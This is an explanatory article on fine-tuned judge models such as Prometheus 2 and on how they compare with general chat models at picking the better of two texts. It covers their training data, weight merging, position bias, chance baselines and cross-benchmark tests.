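# Prometheus and other fine-tuned judge models, and when general chat models are worse at comparing two texts

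## How a language model judges which of two texts is better

A judge model is a language model that assesses texts, usually the answers of other language models. To find out whether a new chatbot is better than the old one, a developer can ask both the same questions, have a judge model pick the better answer to each, and count the wins. Judge models also choose the best of several drafts to show a user and provide feedback for training new models. Many are ordinary chat models prompted to judge. Others have had extra training in judging, such as Prometheus 2, the best-known open example, released in 2024.

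People use language models to judge text because the alternatives are poor. Much of what users ask a chatbot has no single right answer, so a program cannot check replies against an answer key. Older automatic measures count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer, so a good reply that uses different words gets a low mark. Human raters do better, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the practice, known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model), against about 3,000 votes by human experts. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

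### Comparing and scoring

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two texts and picks the better one; some prompts also allow a tie. In direct scoring, it sees one text and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 5. Either format can include a rubric, which is a written statement of the criterion. In *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the rubrics for direct scoring also describe what each score from 1 to 5 means, while those for comparison give only the criterion. In both formats, the judge writes its explanation before its verdict.

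Suppose someone asks why we always see the same side of the Moon. One answer is "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the Earth." Another is "Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until one turn took as long as one orbit." Both are correct, so a judge that scores them one at a time for accuracy may well give each a 5, which is a tie. If the judge sees them side by side and the rubric is how well each answer explains the cause, the second should win, since the first leaves out how spin and orbit came to match. If the rubric is how easily an eight-year-old could follow each answer, a judge could reasonably pick the first.

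Comparing two texts reveals small differences that a five-point scale misses. However, comparing every pair of twenty chatbots takes 190 judgments per question, while scoring each one takes only twenty. Zheng and colleagues point out that scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when someone replaces the judge model. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a guide for practitioners, recommends comparison for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness. It recommends direct scoring for objective checks, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, because users want a yes or no answer there and have little use for a relative one.

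### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general model, a chat or reasoning model without special training in judging. It has been trained on large amounts of text and to follow instructions, so the instructions for judging have to come from the prompt. A user can prompt it to name only the better text, or to answer the question itself first and then compare both texts with its own answer. The output is ordinary text, so it can include reasons.

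A fine-tuned judge starts from an existing language model, its base model, and learns from examples of judgments. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as follows: the judge takes a question *Q* and two responses, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and produces a verdict *V*, with or without an explanation *C*. The training data also include the correct verdict for each input. Developers can use these data in several ways. They can have a stronger model write many judgments, keep those with the correct verdict and train the judge to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). They can show the judge correct and incorrect judgments of the same pair and train it to favour the correct ones, usually with direct preference optimisation. Or they can have the judge write its own judgments and reward it whenever the verdict is right (reinforcement learning), which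 requires no explanations from a stronger model.

A reward model learns from pairs of texts in which a person or a model has marked the better one. It is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. It scores each text separately, and the text with the higher score counts as better. It usually gives no explanation for its scores.

A hybrid called the "typed decision model" has also existed since 2026. It reads both texts together, as a pairwise judge does, but returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models, most of which are language models with further training for this task. A typical general model of 2026 costs 37 times as much per judgment as they do.

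### What counts as the right verdict

Testing a judge requires a ground truth, a record of which text in each pair is better. It can come from human preference, as in MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with expert votes that Zheng and colleagues built. Developers often ultimately care about human preference, but raters disagree with each other and can be wrong on hard questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that people who rate difficult answers may favour one that is longer or sounds more plausible over one that is correct.

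Verdicts from a stronger model are cheaper to collect than human ones. Kim and colleagues use verdicts from large commercial models as the ground truth in several of their tests. A high score on those tests means that the smaller judge's verdicts closely match the larger model's, including its mistakes.

Tan and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeBench, from questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding whose answers a program can check. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Because the test covers only questions with a definite answer, a judge could do well on it and still judge style poorly.

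The choice of ground truth changes which judges look good. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the same 21 general models on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. They measured agreement with the ground truth using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The narrow range on MT-Bench is probably due partly to disagreement among the human raters, since a judge can hardly agree with them much more than they agree with each other.

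### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer the text shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. A judge that sees only one text at a time cannot have this bias. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asking judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders for 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first for 30%, and favoured whichever came second for 5%. An early version of Anthropic's Claude was consistent for only 24% and favoured whichever answer came first for 75%. The test was hard because two answers by the same model to the same question are sometimes indistinguishable even to people.

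How much of this bias remains depends on the judge and on the pairs. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two texts and counted changed verdicts, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. The swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five general models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older OpenAI models. All eight typed decision models still had the bias, with up to 24 changes in 100. Other tests found higher rates for current general models. In *CodeHOI* (2026), where judges compare computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20% of preferences, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 20%. These figures include preferences that would have changed even without reversing the order, and the scenes came from strong models competing with each other, so many pairs were probably close.

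A judge is more likely to change its verdict when the order of the two texts is swapped if the texts are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest. A verdict that changes after a swap also says little about which text is better. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict from the first order was right in 60 to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where it stayed the same after the swap, and in 47 to 51% of those where it changed, which is about what guessing would achieve.

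Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias, because a model can make the same biased choice each time. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a repeat reliability of 0.99 but chose the text in one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

### Consistent accuracy and what guessing scores

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the better text both times. A judge that guesses at random each time would score about 25% on this measure, not the 50% a reader might expect.

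If a judge picks the first text with probability *p* regardless of quality, independently each time, it is right with probability *p* when the better text comes first and 1 − *p* when it comes second. Its chance of being right in both orders is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% if it picks each position equally often and 0% if it always picks the first. A judge that guesses once and keeps the same text in both orders is right in both 50% of the time.

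A pair can count as correct only if the two verdicts agree, so consistent accuracy is the share of pairs with consistent verdicts multiplied by the accuracy among those pairs.

| Judge with no knowledge of quality | Consistent verdicts | Right among those | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh in each order | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses once and sticks to that text | 100% | 50% | 50% |
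| Always picks the text shown first | 0% | none to count | 0% |

The 50% random baseline that Tan and colleagues give for JudgeBench applies only to a guesser that picks the same text in both orders. Inconsistent pairs count as wrong, so a judge can score well below 50% and still do better than chance. One of the fine-tuned judges they tested, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 53.43%, only slightly above that baseline. But it gave consistent verdicts on 81.14% of the pairs, and it was right on about 66% of those (53.43 / 81.14). Each inconsistent pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so its accuracy averaged over both orders was about 63%.

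Before fine-tuning, the base model of the smaller Prometheus 2 chose the first text in 624 of 700 judgments when the prompt asked only for the better output. Its consistent accuracy was 7.43%, while random guessing with the same preference for the first position would be expected to score 9.7%. The score therefore mostly reflects position bias and doesn't show how well the model could tell the texts apart.

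Tan and colleagues count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, so a judge that guesses evenly among "first", "second" and "tie" scores 33%, compared with 25% for one guessing evenly without the tie option. The chance level therefore depends on how often a judge uses each verdict, as *mimeo* (2026) also notes for plain consistency.

Consistency matters less when the aim is to rank many texts, because contradictions on close pairs act as ties and do little harm. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict on 22% of the pairs of school texts, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%. Yet the rankings based on their verdicts matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Consistent accuracy suits someone who needs to trust the verdict on a particular pair, but it can understate how well a judge ranks many texts.

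### One source or two

A pair of texts is same-source if one model or person wrote both, and mixed-source if two different ones did. JudgeBench uses same-source pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer that one model gave to the same question. JudgeBench argues that when the answers come from two models, the weaker model's mistake may be too easy to spot, and the judge may go by differences in style. The judge may also favour its own texts or those of closely related models more than their quality warrants, which is called self-preference. Singh and colleagues build their pairs in the same way, so that a judge has to learn from the quality of the reasoning and cannot rely on a particular model's style.

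That makes for a clean test, but much practical judging compares texts from different sources, such as two chatbots, or a chatbot and a human writer. These pairs have all the differences in style and length that the test designers removed. Whether training for comparison makes a model a better judge, and for which pairs, depends on what the model learns. Examples of judgments could teach it to check what a text claims, which would help with any pair. They could also teach it which writing habits went with the winning texts in its training data, which helps only as long as new texts show the same habits for the same reasons.

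## Prometheus 2: training a model to compare, and how it did against chat models

Prometheus 2 learned to compare texts from 200,000 pairs of answers, all written by GPT-4. The pairs were built from the training data for Prometheus, an earlier judge that scored one text at a time. A team from the South Korean university KAIST and several other institutions built Prometheus. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) explain that GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, was expensive, its workings were secret, and OpenAI could change it without warning. They add that open judges had mostly learned one general notion of a good answer, while a user might want to know something more specific, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss.

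### Scoring single answers

The team called its training set the Feedback Collection. People wrote the first 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 wrote everything else. Given four of these rubrics at a time, it wrote new ones until there were 1,000. For each rubric, it wrote 20 questions to which the rubric applied, and for each question, a reference answer that deserved a 5. It then wrote five more answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 20,000 questions and 100,000 scored answers.

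Each prompt gave GPT-4 a score and asked for an answer that would earn it, so the label is the requested score, which may differ from the one a reader would give. When GPT-4 scored answers from a test set made in the same way, its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The larger of the two Prometheus models, with 13 billion parameters, reached 0.86. It had probably learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when asked for a 2 or a 4, which GPT-4 was not trained to do.

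The team also tried to stop the judge from learning to favour longer answers or one particular score. They told GPT-4 to give each answer as many sentences as the reference answer, and they included 20,000 answers for each of the five scores.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, to read a question, an answer, a rubric and a reference, and to write feedback followed by a score. The reference mattered most. On criteria absent from the training data, the 7-billion-parameter version's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the labels. This fell to 0.75 without the rubric, 0.67 without the written feedback and 0.63 without the reference. A judge given a good answer does not have to solve the problem itself. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt,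 but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

On answers to 45 questions, none about maths or coding, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with human scores. GPT-4 had 0.88 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, had 0.39. The test was small, but this is a good result for an open model of this size. However, Prometheus was trained on only one answer at a time, and it failed when later testers used it to compare two.

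### From scores to pairs

Kim and colleagues built the training pairs for Prometheus 2 from the Feedback Collection, which had five answers to each question, each with a different score. Any two answers to the same question make a pair, and the one with the higher score is the winner. Five answers give ten pairs, so the 20,000 questions give 200,000 pairs, which the team called the Preference Collection.

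Of the ten pairs for each question, four are one point apart, three are two points apart, two are three points apart and one is four points apart. So 60% of the training pairs have a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which makes the training set fairly easy. No pair has equal scores, so the judge was never trained on ties and can only answer A or B. Each letter is the correct verdict 100,000 times, to keep the judge from learning to prefer a position.

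The old feedback discussed one answer at a time, so GPT-4 wrote new feedback for every pair. The prompt stated which answer was better and asked for a comparison of the two that named the winner only at the end. GPT-4 also saw the reference answer, but had to write as though it already knew what a good answer contained. The feedback therefore reads like reasoning that leads to a verdict, although the verdict came first. Five annotators checked 200 examples and found that the feedback fitted the verdict in 99.5% of cases and the criterion in 98.5%. In 88% of cases, they preferred it to the two old pieces of feedback joined together. They did not check whether the verdicts were right.

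GPT-4 wrote all five answers to each question, so both answers in every training pair come from the same model. This keeps the judge from relying on differences in style between models, but it also means the judge gets no practice comparing a long, chatty answer with a terse one, or a fluent but wrong answer from one model with a clumsy but correct answer from another. The losing answer in each pair is also one that GPT-4 made worse on request, so the judge may partly learn to recognize how such answers read, a clue that ordinary pairs lack.

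Written out, the task that the judge learns is:

(instruction, answer A, answer B, reference, criterion) → (feedback, verdict)

The Hugging Face model card, *prometheus 7b v2.0*, gives the full prompt. For the question about why we always see the same side of the Moon, the input would contain the question, the two answers, a model answer and a criterion such as "How well does the answer explain the cause?" The output would be a paragraph of feedback followed by the letter B. The prompt includes an instruction to discuss the answers' similarities and differences directly, instead of describing one answer and then the other. A fixed marker separates the feedback from the letter so that a program can find the verdict.

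### Merging two judges into one

To get one judge for both formats, Kim and colleagues trained two judges, one on each dataset, and merged them. This worked better than training a single judge on both datasets together. They did this with two open chat models from Mistral AI. Mistral-7B-Instruct has 7 billion parameters. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct is larger and has eight parallel sub-networks in each layer, but uses only some of them for any given word. The team trained one copy of each model on the Feedback Collection and another on the Preference Collection.

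A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Both copies started with the same weights, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the simplest merge is an average. If θ_d stands for the weights of the judge that learned direct scoring and θ_p for those of the judge that learned pairwise comparison, the merged weights are:

θ = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the scoring judge counts. Suppose one weight is 0.5000 in the base model, training in scoring raises it to 0.5010, and training in comparison lowers it to 0.4996. With α = 0.5, the merged weight is 0.5 × 0.5010 + 0.5 × 0.4996 = 0.5003. Changes this small are realistic. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually shifts a weight by less than 0.002.

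Prometheus 2 uses a variant called DARE-Linear, which adds a step that Yu and colleagues invented. DARE is short for "drop and rescale". It works on the changes from the base model, which in this example are +0.0010 for scoring and −0.0004 for comparison. It deletes each change with probability *p* and multiplies the surviving ones by 1/(1 − *p*) to make up for the loss. With *p* = 0.5, half of the changes disappear and the others double, to +0.0020 and −0.0008. The merge then adds the weighted average of what is left to the base weight. The example has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 25%:

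| Changes that survive | Merged weight |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.5000 + 0.5 × 0.0020 − 0.5 × 0.0008 = 0.5006 |
| Only the one from scoring | 0.5000 + 0.5 × 0.0020 = 0.5010 |
| Only the one from comparison | 0.5000 − 0.5 × 0.0008 = 0.4996 |
| Neither | 0.5000 |

The average of the four is 0.5003, the same as in the plain merge. Individual weights come out too high or too low, but each step of a model's calculation adds up thousands of them, so the errors largely cancel. The advantage of the method is that the two sets of changes overlap in fewer weights, only a quarter of them here and 1% with *p* = 0.9. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes in a fine-tuned model with little effect on its performance, but without the rescaling, deleting even 30 or 40% made it noticeably worse.

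Kim and colleagues compared the merged judges with judges trained in other ways. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with human raters, excluding pairs the raters called a tie. The averages cover three tests with human labels, including MT-Bench.

| Training | 7B, average | 7B, MT-Bench | 8x7B, average | 8x7B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 64.06 | 63.82 | 74.12 | 71.42 |
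| Scoring only | 64.82 | 56.76 | 64.40 | 53.14 |
| Comparison only | 72.61 | 67.06 | 75.36 | 66.27 |
| Both datasets together | 73.06 | 65.49 | 75.29 | 68.73 |
| Two judges, merged | 73.50 | 70.78 | 79.15 | 71.96 |

(The paper prints 74.56 as the average for the untrained 8x7B model, but the three scores it lists average 74.12.)

Nearly all of the 7B model's improvement came from training on pairs, which raised its average by 8.6 points. Merging added less than one more point. But training the 8x7B model only on pairs lowered its accuracy on MT-Bench from 71.42% to 66.27%, and training it only on single scores lowered it to 53.14%, close to guessing. Yet merging those two trained models produced one that scored 71.96%, slightly above the untrained model.

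Averaging several models can help because their random errors cancel out. To test whether this explained the gain from merging a scoring judge with a comparison judge, Kim and colleagues merged pairs of 7B judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. A merged pair of comparison judges averaged 72.21%, slightly below the 72.61% of a single one, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. The team suggests that scoring and comparing are similar enough to merge without harm but still differ enough to add something to each other.

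Merging might also work partly by undoing damage from the training. Judges trained on different formats have moved away from the base model in different directions, so their average lies closer to it. The experiment with random seeds does not rule this out, because two judges trained on the same format have probably moved in much the same direction, and their average is about as far from the base model as either one. This explanation would fit the 8x7B's recovery on MT-Bench. Merging the comparison judge with the base model would have tested it, but Kim and colleagues do not report such a merge.

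The merging method made little difference to the averages. Across six methods, the 7B judge's mean accuracy on four pairwise tests ranged only from 77.44% to 78.93%. On MT-Bench alone, it ranged from 66.57% to 70.78%, with DARE-Linear highest. The team chose DARE-Linear for its overall results on the same benchmarks they then used to report Prometheus 2's performance. All six versions beat the untrained model on MT-Bench, so the improvement is real, but their average is 68.7%, and 70.78% probably overstates the method's accuracy by a point or two.

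### Accuracy on pairs

Kim and colleagues tested comparison on four sets of pairs, three of which human raters labeled. HHH Alignment contains 221 pairs, which people judged for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty or other qualities. The team took 3,360 pairs from MT-Bench. Auto-J Eval has 1,392 pairs and is the in-domain test of Auto-J, an earlier fine-tuned judge with 13 billion parameters.

Preference Bench, the fourth set, is the in-domain test for Prometheus 2. Its 2,000 pairs do not overlap with the training data, but the team made them the same way. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the labels come from the scores specified in the prompts.

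| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval | Preference Bench (in-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, untrained | 67.42 | 63.82 | 60.94 | 79.40 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.66 | 70.78 | 75.07 | 93.25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, untrained | 77.38 | 71.42 | 73.50 | 84.00 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 85.52 | 71.96 | 79.98 | 90.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.47 | 69.41 | 72.13 | 75.05 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 90.95 | 79.90 | 83.12 | 85.50 |
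| Claude 3 Opus | 94.57 | 77.65 | 82.92 | 89.85 |

Kim and colleagues presented these results at the EMNLP conference in 2024, and they cover chat models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were ahead of both Prometheus 2 models on all three tests with human labels. The 8x7B version came within about 3 points of them on Auto-J Eval but was 8 points behind GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was already close to the 81% rate at which human experts agree with each other when neither calls a tie. The fine-tuned judges did beat the open chat models and, for the most part, GPT-3.5.

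Prometheus 2 beat GPT-4 and Claude only on Preference Bench, and that result means little outside that kind of data. The 7B judge scored higher there than the 8x7B, although it was worse on every test with human labels. GPT-4 agreed with only 85.50% of the labels, even though they derive from its own writing. A judge reaches 93% by learning this dataset's conventions, and understanding better what people prefer would not necessarily help.

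Of the four benchmarks, only MT-Bench clearly pairs answers from different models. Its answers come from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude, and the open models Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA. In Preference Bench, both answers in every pair come from the same model. Kim and colleagues do not state which models wrote the answers in Auto-J Eval. For HHH Alignment, the 2023 paper lists only "Human Annotation" where it names the models behind other tests.

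Training helped less on the mixed-source pairs of MT-Bench than on the same-source pairs of Preference Bench. The 7B model gained 7 points on MT-Bench and 14 on Preference Bench, while the 8x7B model gained half a point and nearly 7 points, respectively. The difference could come from the change of source, or from the criteria, style or labelling method that Preference Bench shares with the training data. The 7B model also gained 14 points on Auto-J Eval, where humans supplied the labels.

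The 8x7B's accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 71.42% to 71.96%, which is too small a change to count as an improvement. Even if all 3,360 pairs were counted, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% would be about 0.8 points, and the team ran each pairwise test only once. HHH Alignment has far fewer pairs and a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the 7B judge's 1.8-point deficit against GPT-3.5 there could also be chance.

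Kim and colleagues write that Prometheus 2 at least halved the gap between earlier fine-tuned judges and the commercial models on tests outside its own domain. This is true on Auto-J Eval, where Auto-J trailed GPT-4 by 6.5 points and the 8x7B version of Prometheus 2 trailed it by 3.1. On MT-Bench, the gap shrank by less than half. Auto-J scored 69.12%, which was 10.8 points behind GPT-4, and the 8x7B was 7.9 points behind.

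The results are somewhat different when ties are possible. Prometheus 2 cannot declare a tie when it compares two answers, so for pairs that might be ties, the team first had each judge score both answers separately and used a comparison only where the scores differed. On MT-Bench, the trained 7B model scored 50.45%, below its untrained base at 53.81% and GPT-4 at 60.38%. On Auto-J Eval, the 8x7B model scored 58.41%, above GPT-4 at 52.80% but below Claude at 60.70%. These figures depend on how often a judge gives two answers the same score, so they are a poor guide to how well it compares answers.

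The team also had each judge score the two answers separately and took the higher score as its choice. Compared with judging the answers side by side, the 7B judge dropped from 70.78% to 63.24% on MT-Bench, the 8x7B from 71.96% to 61.67% and GPT-4 from 79.90% to 68.04%. Part of the fall is because equal scores counted as wrong, but anyone picking between two texts does better to show the judge both together.

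Prometheus 2 may have compared texts less well in the tests with human labels because they provided no reference answer, while every prompt in its training included one. Kim and colleagues tested direct scoring both with and without a reference. Removing it lowered the 7B judge's correlation with human scores on the FLASK benchmark from 0.545 to 0.425. GPT-4's correlation fell about half as much, from 0.679 to 0.616. The team did not test whether a reference would improve Prometheus 2's comparisons on human-labelled pairs.

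### Why the chat models lagged

Open models that hadn't been trained as judges were worse at comparing two texts, even though they had been trained on far more text than any judge's training set contains and could often answer the questions themselves. This may be because their verdicts were in an unusable form, weren't based on the criterion or contradicted each other, or because the models were too small.

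Unusable verdicts were common. Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, their own open chat model, as a judge. Depending on which of three prompts they used, a program could not read between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs. The model would say in an ordinary sentence which answer was better but leave out the required code. Llama-2-Chat had the same problem in tests for the first Prometheus paper, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed the format when the prompt was clear.

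For someone running thousands of comparisons, that alone is a good reason to use a fine-tuned judge. But it cannot explain the gaps in the accuracy table, because when an output was unreadable, Kim and colleagues reran the prompt until they got a readable verdict. The untrained 7B model's score of 63.82% on MT-Bench already includes these reruns.

Weak use of the criterion is harder to assess. A chat model could read a rubric about suitability for children and then pick the answer that seems better overall. One result from the original Prometheus project suggests this may happen. Kim and colleagues trained a second judge from the same 13-billion-parameter base model, using only 12 broad criteria such as factuality and readability. On HHH Alignment, with each answer scored separately, it was right on 67.42% of the pairs. Without this training, the base model scored 73.76%, and Prometheus,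 trained with 1,000 criteria, scored 79.19%. Variety in the criteria may well have mattered, but the two judges also learned from different questions and answers, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

Other results count against this explanation. MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval each use a single general criterion, so a judge has little to ignore, yet the 7B model still gained 7 and 14 points on them. Preference Bench has specific criteria, but the answer GPT-4 wrote to earn a 5 is probably also better in most other respects than the one it wrote to earn a 2, so a judge could ignore the criterion and still do well. A proper test would use pairs like the two Moon answers, where changing the criterion changes the winner. None of the four benchmarks does this systematically.

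The evidence for inconsistency is better, at least for small models. In Zheng and colleagues' test of position bias, Vicuna-13B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 11 to 16% of pairs before it was trained as a judge. They then trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better reply, and restricted its output to "A", "B" or "tie". Its consistency rose to 65%, equal to GPT-4's, and the restriction eliminated unreadable outputs. On other votes from the same website, it agreed with people 85.5% of the time when ties were left out, against 87% for GPT-4. This test was in-domain, but it used human labels and pairs from mixed sources.

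The base model of the smaller Prometheus 2 also had a strong bias towards the first text, as described earlier. The 7B model's whole gain on MT-Bench could therefore come from a weaker position bias, without any better understanding of the answers. Suppose that a judge decides some pairs by position alone and is right on half of them, and assume that it is right on 80% of the rest. Its accuracy would rise from 63.82% to 70.78% if the share of pairs it decided by position fell from 54% to 31%.

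Kim and colleagues measured transitivity, meaning that a judge that prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. They did not publish results for swapped orders. On pairs like those in the training data, training raised the 7B model's score from 87.10% to 97.60% and the 8x7B's from 90.45% to 96.75%. GPT-4 scored 95.70%. Both models became more consistent, but only the 7B became clearly more accurate on MT-Bench, so inconsistency apparently did not explain the gap between the 8x7B and GPT-4.

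A model's number of parameters is a poor predictor of its score. The 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat scored 50.39%, 49.61% and 60.88% on MT-Bench. The largest is ten times the size of Mistral-7B-Instruct but scored lower on MT-Bench and 10 points lower on Auto-J Eval.

A model's general ability predicts its accuracy much better. Mixtral with no training in judging beat both the equally untrained Mistral and GPT-3.5 on all four tests, so not every open chat model of the time was bad at comparing. On the three tests with human labels, untrained Mixtral averaged 74.1%, and the 7B version of Prometheus 2 averaged 73.5%. Switching from Mistral to Mixtral therefore improved accuracy about as much as training Mistral on 300,000 examples of judgments.

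## Four fine-tuned judges tried on each other's tests

Prometheus 2 beat GPT-4 only on a test built like its own training data. In *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same weakness in the released versions of four earlier judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and the first Prometheus) by trying each on the tests made for the others.

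In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained the chat model Vicuna on 100,000 questions, each with two answers, mostly from 11 open models. GPT-4 had scored both answers and given its reasons, and JudgeLM learned to do the same. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on 300,000 pairs of answers written by five models of about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-3.5 supplied the verdicts ("1", "2" or "tie"), and the team threw out pairs where the verdict changed when they swapped the answers. Auto-J, from *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, learned both to compare answers and to score them, using user queries from 58 scenarios. The first Prometheus learned only to score single answers.

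JudgeLM and PandaLM therefore had something that Prometheus 2 lacked, which was practice on pairs from different models.

### Swapping the tests

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge matched the test's labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 78.98 | 68.17 | 46.6 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.19 | 72.27 | 54.6 |
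| Prometheus 13B, both answers at once | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 |
| Prometheus 13B, each answer scored separately | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57 | 64.36 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4 | 85.28 | 74.07 | 56.3 |

Prometheus did so badly when given two answers at once that it probably wasn't judging them. A tie is a possible verdict on the first two tests, so guessing evenly among the three verdicts would score 33%. Prometheus was prompted to write two scores but had been trained to write only one. Many outputs may have been unusable, or the two scores may often have been equal. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test more than doubled but was still 18 points below GPT-3.5's.

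The judges trained on pairs had the opposite problem. On Prometheus's own test of scoring single answers, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels and GPT-4's had 0.74, but Auto-J reached only 0.61, PandaLM 0.42 and JudgeLM 0.40. JudgeLM rose to 0.65 when the team made the task look like a comparison by putting the reference in the place of the first answer. It could apparently tell good answers from bad ones, but only in the format it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues had already found that versions of JudgeLM trained without reference answers did poorly when given one, and vice versa. They fixed this by training on a mix of both kinds of example.

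All four judges were also trained on single questions and answers. Huang and colleagues tested them on MT-Bench conversations that included a follow-up question. The four judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

But a judge that kept to its own format did fairly well on tests made for other judges. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM beat GPT-3.5 on both of the comparison tests made for other judges. GPT-4's lead also depends on who wrote the labels. GPT-4 is 8 points ahead of Auto-J on JudgeLM's test, where GPT-4 itself wrote them, but less than 2 points ahead on PandaLM's test, where people did. The cross-tests are good evidence that these judges could not change format, but much weaker evidence that they could not compare unfamiliar texts.

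### When the worse answer looks better

A harder test for a judge is a pair in which the worse answer is the more polished one. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a set of such pairs, called LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. One pair answers the question "What happened on October 1, 2017 in Catalonia?" The better answer is a single sentence saying there was an independence referendum. The other is a well-written paragraph about Catalonia's location, culture and independence movement that omits what happened that day.

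LLMBar has 100 ordinary pairs and 319 adversarial ones. For the largest adversarial group, the team had a weak model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, answer an instruction. They then found a similar but different instruction and took the answer to that one from a better writer, usually a stronger model. The second answer reads better but follows the wrong instruction. To keep only hard cases, they collected eight verdicts on each pair from judges based on ChatGPT and dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs.

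In the table, the results for the four fine-tuned judges come from Huang and colleagues and the rest from Zeng and colleagues, using a plain prompt. The adversarial column shows the mean score across four groups of pairs, and guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0 | 26.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0 | 28.3 |
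| Prometheus 7B, both answers at once | 53.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 77.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0 | 32.0 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 82.0 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 73.1 |

All four fine-tuned judges did far worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs, so they must have been systematically choosing the polished answer. JudgeLM and PandaLM did this even though they were trained on pairs of answers from different models. That training may even have made the problem worse, since the better-written answer in their training data was probably the better one most of the time.

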